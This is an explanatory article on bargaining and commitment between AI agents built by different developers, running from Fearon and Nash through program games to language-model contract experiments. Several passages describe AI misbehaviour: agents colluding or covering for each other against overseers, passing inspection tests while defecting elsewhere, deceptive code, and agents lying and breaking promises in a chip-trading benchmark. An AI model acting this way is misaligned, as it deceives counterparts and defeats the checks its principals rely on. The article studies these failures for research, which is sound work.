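# Cooperation and bargaining between independently developed AI systems, and the place of humans in their agreements

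## Why AI systems with different principals need agreements

Researchers in cooperation and bargaining between AI systems study how AI agents that serve different people or organisations reach agreements, and whether they keep them. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions or makes offers, rather than only answering questions. Its principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues reported that groups of agents were already trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to military commanders, though such groups were still fairly rare.

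Suppose firm A and firm B each believe they have booked the same large computer cluster for the same week, and each sends its agent to settle the matter. Both agents may be doing exactly what their principals want, but they still conflict because their principals do. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

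If one company had built both agents, it could at least have given them a common rule to follow when they meet. Independently developed agents share no training, so nobody has designed them to be compatible. Neither agent is guaranteed to be able to check how the other works or whether the other's statements are true. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) describe two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, then deploy those systems without coordinating. Hammond and colleagues note that fixes that require every agent to run the same learning algorithm, or that rewrite the agents' goals, will probably not help when private, self-interested developers build the agents.

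### Why conflict is wasteful and still happens

A fight uses up part of what the parties are fighting over. If they could foresee the result, they could agree on it in advance and avoid the loss. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated this as the central puzzle about war and asked what stops rational states from reaching such a deal. He wrote about states, but he remarked that his analysis parallels the economics of lawsuits and out-of-court settlements, which is close to the case of two firms and one cluster.

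In his model, the whole prize is worth 1, and *x* is the share that goes to A. If the two sides fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the fight reduces A's payoff by *c*<sub>A</sub> and B's by *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A on average, and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both sides prefer a peaceful split to a fight whenever *x* lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

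Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A gains from any deal that gives it more than 0.5, and B gains as long as it gets more than 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. So both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a fight. The width of this range, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal.

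The result needs only three assumptions: A has some true probability of winning, even if the parties disagree about it; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the prize can be divided. A week on a cluster, for example, can be divided into hours. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes, such as a throne or a single contract, explain much conflict, because the side that gets the prize can pay the other, the two can link the dispute to another one, or they can draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts.

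In nearly every dispute, there is a deal that both sides would prefer to no deal. Failing to reach it is a bargaining failure. Fearon finds two convincing explanations for how rational parties could fail this way. They may have private information, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

### Private information

Each firm knows things the other does not, such as how strong its own paperwork is, how badly it needs the cluster and what it would do without it. If this private information makes both sides optimistic, the range of splits both would accept can vanish. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B has looked at different documents and puts A's chance at only 0.3. A will not take less than 0.5. B now expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight and will not let A have more than 0.4, so no split satisfies both. With costs of 0.1 each, this happens whenever A's estimate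 of its chance exceeds B's by more than 0.2.

Two sides can end up fighting even when they agree about who would probably win. Suppose both think A has a 0.6 chance of winning, but A does not know what a fight would cost B. A thinks there is a one in four chance that the cost is 0.1 and a three in four chance that it is 0.3, and A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A asks for just under 0.7, B accepts either way. If A asks for just under 0.9, B accepts when its cost is high and fights when its cost is low. The higher demand gives A about 0.9 three times out of four and otherwise the 0.5 it expects from a fight after its own costs. That averages about 0.8, so A does better with the higher demand, even though it leads to a wasteful fight one time in four.

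Fearon argues that B can't solve this just by telling A how much it would lose in a fight. If claiming that it would lose little gets B a better offer, B will make that claim whether or not it is true, and A learns nothing from it. A statement is informative only when it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would not want to make. States mobilise troops for this reason, but doing so can itself bring on the war.

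Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how hard the problem is to solve. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew how a decade of reform had improved its army. But it could not usefully share this knowledge with Russia. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about the quality of its troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it.

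An agent that bargains for a firm has secrets of the same kind, such as the highest price its principal would pay. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI may not remove these failures, because they come from incentives and not from a lack of skill. That seems right, since the parties in Fearon's model are perfectly rational and still fight. But AI could change how parties prove their claims. Software can be open to inspection in ways that a general staff is not, so programs that read each other's code might be able to verify claims that states have to take on trust.

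### The inability to commit

Even when both sides know the odds and costs of a fight, they can still end up fighting if neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers mutual peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce it, a promise not to shoot is worth little. Repeated dealings often make cooperation safe, but they do not help here because the victim would not survive to the next encounter.

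In the model, an advantage to striking first can prevent agreement. Suppose that no court will hear the dispute over the cluster and that whoever occupies it first is hard to dislodge. A wins with probability 0.75 if it moves first and 0.45 if B does. If a fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, A holds back only for a share above 0.65, and B holds back only if A's share is below 0.55. Some splits would still be better for both than a fight, but under any split at least one system gains by seizing the cluster first. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare among states. He suspects that a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of acceptable splits and makes other problems harder to handle.

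He considers shifts in power the more common danger. Suppose the cluster comes free every week, each side values next week's slot at nine tenths of this week's, and the winner of a fight keeps the cluster for good. If this week's slot is worth 1, all the weeks together are worth 10. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this week but will be 0.9 from next week on, because A's developer is about to release a stronger model. Both sides would prefer a permanent 60–40 split, worth 6 to A and 4 to B, to fighting now, which is worth 5.9 to A and 3.9 to B.

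But next week A will be strong enough to demand 91 per cent, and nothing in the agreement prevents it. Even if A gives B everything this week, B can expect only 1.81 in total. So B fights now for its 3.9. It understands A's motives perfectly, but it fears the peace it would have to accept later. AI developers replace their models often, sometimes within months, so this problem may be more severe for agents than for states.

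Both sides in these examples lack a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that the other party has good reason to believe. Enforcement can supply one by penalizing breaches of an agreement or making them impossible. It can come from a court, the rules of a trading platform, program code, or perhaps an AI that the parties build jointly.

Fearon treats each side as a single actor and deliberately sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the gains while others suffer the harm. This omission matters for AI because an agent and its principal are separate parties, and the principal suffers the harm from a conflict. An agent that gives too little weight to that harm could turn down a deal that its principal would have gladly accepted.

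### Which of the acceptable deals

Even with full information and perfect enforcement, A and B can still disagree about which split to choose. Splits of 0.52 and 0.68 both lie inside the range, so both sides prefer either one to fighting, but A prefers 0.68 and B prefers 0.52.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured from where that side would be without a deal. In the running example, the product is (*x* − 0.5)(0.7 − *x*). At *x* = 0.55 it is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, and it peaks at 0.01 when *x* = 0.6, where both sides gain equally, by 0.1 each. Nash showed that the rule gives equal profits whenever the parties can pay each other and value money in proportion to its amount.

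When they can only barter, the answer is less obvious. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them and value each one differently. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise their sum from 17 to 18 but lower their product to 56. Nash's theory doesn't use the sum, because each person's scale of value is arbitrary and Bill's units can't be added to Jack's.

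Nash derived the product rule from four conditions. The parties should not settle for one outcome if another is better for both. If their positions are interchangeable, their gains should be equal. Removing options they did not choose should not change their choice. And the result should not depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction. No other rule meets all four conditions. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes the best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which drops the condition about removed options and gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

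The choice between such rules can decide whether independently developed agents reach a deal at all, though it hardly matters for agents from a single designer, so long as they all use the same rule. Stastny and colleagues show this with a game in which two players must each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing. A developer who wants the largest total trains an agent to play B, while one who cares most about the worse-off player trains an agent to play S. Under Nash's rule, the players would choose between the two outcomes with a coin toss that both can see. If the first player plays B and the second plays S, both get nothing, even though either developer could defend its rule as fair.

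The same researchers found that learning algorithms that cooperate well in simpler games failed on problems like this one. Agents that could switch between several fairness rules cooperated considerably more. However, an agent that readily accommodates other rules is also easier to exploit. One team trained both sides, so the experiments only simulate separate development. The agents were also small learning programs, not language models.

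### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents whose goals partly differ end up with one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This broad definition includes every bargaining failure, and it covers lawsuits and exhausted fisheries as well as wars. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically secret and harmful to someone outside the agreement, as when sellers jointly keep prices high.

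To illustrate miscoordination, they trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One copy learned American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the original model. Both models came from one developer and had the same goal, but a difference in later training was enough to make them incompatible.

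The authors expect better communication to reduce this sort of failure. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes because they pursue the wrong incentives more effectively. Collusion also shows that an agreement can hold and still be harmful. If two agents divide up tasks or customers, they may avoid conflict with each other but leave the customers with nobody else to turn to.

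### Where the field came from

In *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985), the Stanford computer scientists Rosenschein and Genesereth observed that researchers studying groups of artificial agents had almost all assumed the agents' goals were identical or compatible. They named this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. One of their examples was an automated secretary that has to arrange a meeting with another secretary, human or automated, while properly representing its owner's wishes.

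In Rosenschein and Genesereth's scheme, each agent submits a list of the joint actions it would accept. The agents must carry out an action that appears on every list, and a fair arbiter picks one if there are several. Rosenschein and Genesereth proved that, if all the agents make their offers rationally, none of them needs to list an outcome that is worse for everybody than some other outcome. They had not been able to prove a comparable result for agents that cannot communicate, because such agents may have no way to settle on one of several good outcomes.

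Work on automated negotiation continued, but as Baumann notes, most of machine learning's best-known results with more than one player came from two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which leaves nothing to bargain over. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), a group mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a research programme to correct this imbalance. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, they named the programme and listed the abilities that cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems. Many of their examples involve self-driving cars. A car in heavy traffic, for instance, may be willing to let another cut in only if the other commits to moving on and not staying in the lane. They also warned that these abilities can be used to exclude or coerce others,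 and that it may be hard to teach an agent the cooperative uses without the harmful ones.

The early models assumed much that independently developed agents will have to establish for themselves. Rosenschein and Genesereth compelled their agents to honour a deal, so the first question is what makes a real agreement hold. Nash gave each bargainer full knowledge of the other's preferences, but agents from different developers start without that knowledge, so the second question is what they can understand of each other. Neither model has a principal who watches the bargaining or overrules its result, so the third question is what humans can see and change in an agreement between agents.

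## Agents that can read each other's decision rules

A promise between two agents is easier to believe if each can read the other's decision rule. The usual test case is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose firms A and B now share the cluster, and their agents must each choose once, at the same moment, whether to keep to an agreed timetable (cooperate) or flood the machines with extra jobs (defect). If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Whatever the other does, each agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so two rational agents both defect and get 0. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs to study programs that read each other.

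In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a different version, the program game. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's text before it chooses. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit it, both get 2. If B then swaps in any other program, the texts no longer match, A's program defects, and B gets at most 0. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's text makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee it.

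### Programs written by different developers

Tennenholtz's program is of little use to independently developed agents. If B's developer writes the same rule but names one variable differently, the texts differ and both programs defect. The developers could agree on a text in advance, but then they would have to settle much of the bargain before their agents met.

One repair is to have the program check what the other program will do, regardless of how the other developer wrote it. The program searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit this program, because it cooperates only when the opponent will too.

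Two such programs will cooperate with each other, although their rules seem circular because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs then find that proof and cooperate. In 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell showed that the argument still works when the programs can search only up to a limit, provided the limit is high enough. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same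 code.

Even when two developers both write programs that are willing to cooperate, a small difference in design can let one program exploit the other. A more trusting developer might reverse the cautious program's default, so that the program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that when the cautious program meets the trusting one, the cautious one defects and gets 3, while the trusting one cooperates and gets −1. Their proof uses the fact that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long one. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways, and since nothing can exploit the cautious one, it must be the one that defects. By the same symmetry, two copies of the trusting program defect against each other, because two copies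 of the cautious one cooperate.

These searches are impractical because there are far too many possible proofs. Running a program to find out what it will do takes less computation, but if A's program runs B's and B's runs A's, the chain never ends. In Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution, a program has a small probability, say 0.05, of cooperating without simulating the other. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does.

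When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, the one before copies it, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate. If the opponent always defects, the program cooperates only one time in twenty, and the opponent averages 0.15. An opponent that cooperates with probability *p* averages 0.15 + 1.85*p*, so it does best by always cooperating, when it averages 2.

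Simulation works whatever language or style the other developer used, but it requires a complete, runnable copy of the other agent. Reading code without a method like this has worked poorly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored it and played at random.

### What programs can agree on

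In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a much more general result, the commitment folk theorem. If players can submit commitments that depend on each other's commitments, they can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs as an equilibrium, provided each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the cluster game that minimum is 0, which either side can secure by defecting, so a payoff of 2 each qualifies. The firms could also toss a coin that both can see, with both cooperating on heads and only B cooperating on tails. A would then average 2.5 and B 0.5, and this deal would also be an equilibrium.

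So the theorem shows that many agreements are possible, but it doesn't determine which one the parties will reach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that the parties may be unable to choose one unless they agree on what would happen without a deal. If each expects the other to back down, neither sees any gain in an even split. Stastny and colleagues found the same difficulty with rival fairness rules, and better commitments don't remove it. The economists Peters and Szentes separately objected in 2012 that the programs in the theorem's proof cooperate only with the exact programs of the chosen equilibrium, so they are as fragile as Tennenholtz's.

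The theorem also leaves out private information, which was one of Fearon's two explanations for war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the approach to cover it. In the paper's example, country 1 offers to divide a territory with country 2 but doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong, so it may gamble on a low offer that a strong country 2 would reject. Country 2 could let inspectors in to see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak point, but not if it had to guess. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war when it rejects a low offer.

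DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Country 2 commits to admitting the inspectors only if country 1 has already made a matching commitment, which includes accepting the agreed split and not using what it learns to attack. If country 1 has committed to anything else, country 2 reveals nothing and adopts the policy that hurts country 1 most. Similarly, an agent that negotiates prices could prove the highest price its principal would pay, but only to a program already bound to a particular way of dividing the gain.

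With commitments of this kind, the players can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure while the others punished it and withheld their private information. Earlier theorems also required that no player could gain by lying about its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton drop this condition because they assume that disclosure is verifiable, so a player can stay silent but can't lie. They also give a version for actual programs, built on Oesterheld's simulation method, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. They present these results as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities.

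### Commitments made before the bargaining starts

In a program game, the players submit finished programs at the same time, and theorists usually look for an equilibrium. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops both assumptions. It divides the interaction into two phases, and the second begins once both agents know the single program that the other has committed to.

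Before that moment, an agent may make partial commitments, which rule out some programs without settling on one. For example, it might commit never to accept less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular theory of rational choice. DiGiovanni also suggests putting strong norms of impartial bargaining into a model's specification, where outsiders can check them. Partial commitments let an agent bind itself early and settle the details after it has learned more or found better ways to commit.

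The agent can also open or close information channels, such as a server trusted by both sides that shows what each has committed to. Closing a channel can discourage the other side from making a high demand. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. In the meantime, B might commit to a high demand in the hope that A will learn of it and give way. If A visibly closes its channel, B's demand can no longer influence A, so B has less reason to make it. The danger is that B may close its channel too, so that each commits without knowing what the other has committed to.

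In the second phase, each agent reports its demand and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as walk away or start a conflict. These policies can be conditional. For example, one of DiGiovanni's programs demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. But if A has locked in a demand for 50 per cent and B for 70, the demands total 120 per cent, and each agent does what it said it would do if bargaining failed.

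The agents collide because each had to choose its commitment without knowing the other's. Neither of Fearon's explanations accounts for this collision, since DiGiovanni assumes no private information and fully credible commitments.

In a follow-up essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni asks why agents this capable couldn't simply coordinate. B could read A's program before choosing its own demand. But A can foresee this and add a clause to demand more from any agent that has read the program. Suppose the clause would leave B with 30 per cent. If B instead demands 70 without reading the program, it gets 70 if A's program gives way, and otherwise ends up in a fight that is worth 10 to B. B then does better on average by demanding 70 without reading whenever it thinks A's program has more than a one in three chance of giving way.

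B could instead choose a program that lowers its demand if their demands would clash, but A can add a clause that exploits this too. The remaining hope is that A and B reason so similarly that each can count on the other to make a matching choice. DiGiovanni doubts this will always work, because agents with the same theory of rational choice may still notice different evidence or model the situation differently. Copies of a single model would presumably be more likely to make matching choices than agents from separate developers.

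This is why DiGiovanni does not assume equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best reply to what the other actually does, so in effect each has predicted the other correctly. But in his model an agent may have good reason to avoid the information that would make its prediction correct. DiGiovanni considers the objection that capable agents could learn to predict each other from past behaviour. He replies that earlier dealings may have involved lower stakes, and that the other agent has probably changed its beliefs since, so it is unclear what to infer from those dealings. He prefers to ask what each agent might plausibly believe about the other and work out what it would then do.

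The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, not experiments. It also assumes that A can tell, or at least guess, that B has looked. DiGiovanni doesn't think conflict is inevitable. His model leaves out the strategic choices of the agents' developers, so it can't show how much people could do to prevent conflict.

### Making failure less costly

If the parties can't agree on what to demand, they may still be able to agree to make a clash less harmful. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea as a safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without it, however the bargaining would have gone, and sometimes better off.

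Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken, a game in which each side wants to insist while the other backs down. Suppose firms A and B send delegates to settle who gets the cluster. Before the delegates meet, the firms sign a binding agreement that changes what each outcome leads to. The table lists A's payoff first.

| What the delegates do | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
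|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A insists, B backs down | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A backs down, B insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both back down | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The improvement comes from an option that B would never choose on its own, which is to hand over the whole cluster. This is worth 8 to A and nothing to B. B always gets more by backing down, but no other outcome gives the two firms a total as high as 8. Under the agreement, B hands over the cluster unless both delegates insist. In return, A pays B 3 if only A's delegate insists, 5 if only B's does, and 4 if both back down. If both insist, the firms hold a lottery in which they actually clash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both back down, which gives each firm an average of −2.

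Every payoff in the last column is half the old one plus 2.5, so the delegates face the same strategic problem as before. In both versions, for example, a delegate does equally well by insisting or backing down if it thinks the other will insist with probability one in six. Neither delegate has any reason to soften or harden its position. The firms therefore need to agree only that the delegates would play both versions the same way, and can disagree about who would have won. The argument depends mostly on that assumption, which would fail for agents that respond to a game's description as well as its payoffs.

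There may also be several safe improvements, some better for A and others for B, and the firms must then bargain over which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld examined this with 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine moves per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements available much more often, but also tended to make choosing between them harder.

Agents can build a similar safeguard into their programs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call it renegotiation. Each program has a default, such as A's demand for 50 per cent or B's for 70. If the defaults clash and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. This avoids the problem that DiGiovanni describes with programs that simply lower their demands, because a renegotiating program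 departs from its default only if the other side would have made the same demands against that default. An opponent that raises its demand to take advantage therefore loses the benefit. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of this work, agents plausibly have an individual incentive to use such strategies. If all of them do, each is sure to get at least as much as it would from the trade it likes least.

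### Whether one neural network can check another's commitment

All of these methods assume that an agent can confirm what rule the other will follow. That is reasonable for a ten-line program, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and an agent could have all of them without understanding what the model will do. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, notes that early work on AI safety often imagined elegant systems that could read each other's source code, whereas modern training tends to produce opaque ones. She suggests that independently trained systems might even be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, since people share an evolutionary history. Much greater intelligence might not solve this problem either. Scientists have studied the nematode worm for years and still can't explain most of what its nervous system does,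 though it has only 302 neurons.

Leskelä also describes a way to cheat that inspection could miss. An agent might secretly change something in its surroundings that will later work in its favour, and then rebuild itself to be perfectly readable. Her alternatives include chains of agents that already trust one another and a far more powerful arbitrator that the parties build together.

Cryptography can solve part of the problem by proving that a particular network produced a particular output, which prevents an agent from showing one model and running another. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that methods of the time could do this for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but that running the network then took 10 to 20 times as long. A bargaining partner most needs to know what the network will do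 in new situations, which this kind of proof doesn't show.

Testing can fail in a similar way. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change its program's behaviour without changing what the other player sees, inspecting programs doesn't affect the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, both therefore defect. If B can only test A's agent on sample cases, A can submit an agent that behaves well on those cases and defects elsewhere. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them from the real negotiation.

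Partial knowledge of another program's decision rule may still be enough for cooperation, depending on how much confidence each program requires. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight simple programs and varied how much each could learn about the program it faced. When programs required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating and inspection removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed inspection to remove 14 per cent of the uncertainty when the evidence came from behaviour, and 7 per cent when it came from code. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

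These figures come from a short list of known programs, and the paper acknowledges that such programs differ greatly from neural networks. It also describes the cooperation itself as a possible danger. If people rely on agents to check each other's work, agents that understand each other well may cover for each other instead.

### Language models that read and write the rules

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by putting the commitment into a short program or text that controls the agent's actions. The other side then has to understand only that text, not the whole network. Language models can often work out what such a program will do without a formal proof, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters.

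*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models read such programs. Models had to predict whether each of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 per cent of its predictions correct when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84 per cent when they also replaced every other name in the code with random characters. Later models have overtaken o4-mini, but its error rate of about one in eight shows that reading a program this way can fall well short of proving what it will do. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict, which is a difficulty for Oesterheld's repair because it relies on randomness.

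The same researchers then had agents write programs to play against each other, revising them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. In the first round, most programs inspected the opponent's code directly, but later ones relied more on the history of play. Agents instructed to deceive sometimes wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead its reader, though they did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that maximised their own payoff took over. One model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote every program, so the experiment can't show how well agents from different developers would read each other.

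Glass provides some evidence on that question with a game in which strategies are short documents in plain English. One player has a sum of money and must either share it equally with the other or take it all, and its strategy can depend on what the other's document says. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the first player's strategy required. With nine strategies, there were 81 decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, and another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 78. All the disagreements were about borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counted as reciprocal. Models from two developers can therefore read the same short rule in nearly the same way, which Tennenholtz's program could not do with two differently written texts.

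The most successful strategy was to share if and only if the other player would share. When two such strategies meet, their text is equally consistent with both players sharing and both taking. Claude, which acted as the interpreter, chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the interpreter, not to the strategies. If each agent used its own interpreter, the two interpreters would have to resolve the ambiguity in the same way. And since the interpreter made every decision, no player could break its word.

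Another experiment, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a language-model agent can be made to follow such a rule. The researchers gave agents a surrogate goal, something harmless that opponents can threaten instead of what the principal values. For example, an agent might care as much about an opponent burning the opponent's own money as about the opponent spending that money to hurt the principal. The opponent can then threaten to burn the money, and if bargaining fails, the principal loses nothing it cares about. The researchers tried prompting the model, training it further, and scaffolding, which is ordinary code that surrounds the model and guides its decisions. Scaffolding worked best.

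That result is encouraging for verification, because ordinary code is also the part of an agent that an outsider can read most easily. But the researchers built these agents themselves. An opponent from another developer would need evidence that the code it read was the code actually running, and it might have little reason to believe this without a contract enforced from outside.

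## Contracts that language-model agents negotiate and carry out

Agents that can't check each other's code can still rely on each other if an outside mechanism enforces their contracts. Each agent needs to know what the contract requires and what happens to a party that breaks it, but not how the other makes decisions. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents write such contracts and measured how much the contracts helped.

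### A game of chips and promises

The CT-Bench test is a game for two players, Red and Blue, on a four-by-four board. Both start in the top left corner and try to reach the bottom right. Those two squares are green, and seven of the others are red and seven are blue. Each move uses one chip of the new square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips, so either may need a colour it doesn't have. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't scores nothing.

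The shortest route takes six moves. If both players take it, they can score 70 each. On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can finish without the other's help. On another 20, each player needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help, which gives Red the stronger bargaining position.

In the main version of the game, the players can't swap chips directly. They can only promise to pay for each other's later moves, and nothing forces them to keep these promises. Once Red no longer needs Blue, it can refuse to pay for Blue's last squares. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one side commits resources early and then depends on the other to deliver later. Fearon described the same inability to commit on a larger scale, between states.

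The researchers tested six models released in 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. In most games, a model played a copy of itself. The researchers instructed each agent to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. They also gave it the best route for each player, so that the results would depend more on bargaining than on finding a path. Without contracts, the agents broke 32 per cent of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller Qwen model.

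### Three ways to write the contract

The agents could negotiate a contract for up to eight turns before the first move. In one form, they agreed which squares each would supply the chips for. A separate judge, the larger Qwen model, turned their agreement into a short structured file, which both agents had to accept. Whenever a player moved to a listed square, the game automatically took the chip from the other player. If the other player had no such chip left, that other player's score fell to zero.

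In the natural-language form, which had no file, the judge kept the whole negotiation and reread it at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the proposed move. In the third form, the agents negotiated over points instead of squares. They agreed how much of its 20-point reward for finishing each agent would give the other, and the game transferred those points at the end. Under all three forms, the agents could still make unenforced promises during play.

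| Contract | Share of highest joint score | Games in which both finish | Games in which both do better than alone (unequal boards only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Squares, as code | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Squares, in natural language | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Points, as code | 78% | 62% | 10% |

### One contract from proposal to execution

In one game that Wyse and colleagues reproduce, two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiate over a board that neither can finish without the other's help. Red opens by offering Blue red chips for use on two squares. Blue points out that one of the squares is blue, so a red chip is useless there. Blue also falsely claims that it could finish alone by a longer route. Red believes this and offers better terms.

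Red's new offer includes a red chip for the goal, which is green, and leaves out a red square on Blue's route. Blue corrects the list, and both agents accept these terms:

| Square | Who moves there | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | Red | Blue, with a blue chip |
| (2,1) | Red | Blue, with a blue chip |
| (3,2) | Red | Blue, with a blue chip |
| (2,0) | Blue | Red, with a red chip |
| (3,1) | Blue | Red, with a red chip |
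| (3,3) | Blue | Red, with a green chip |

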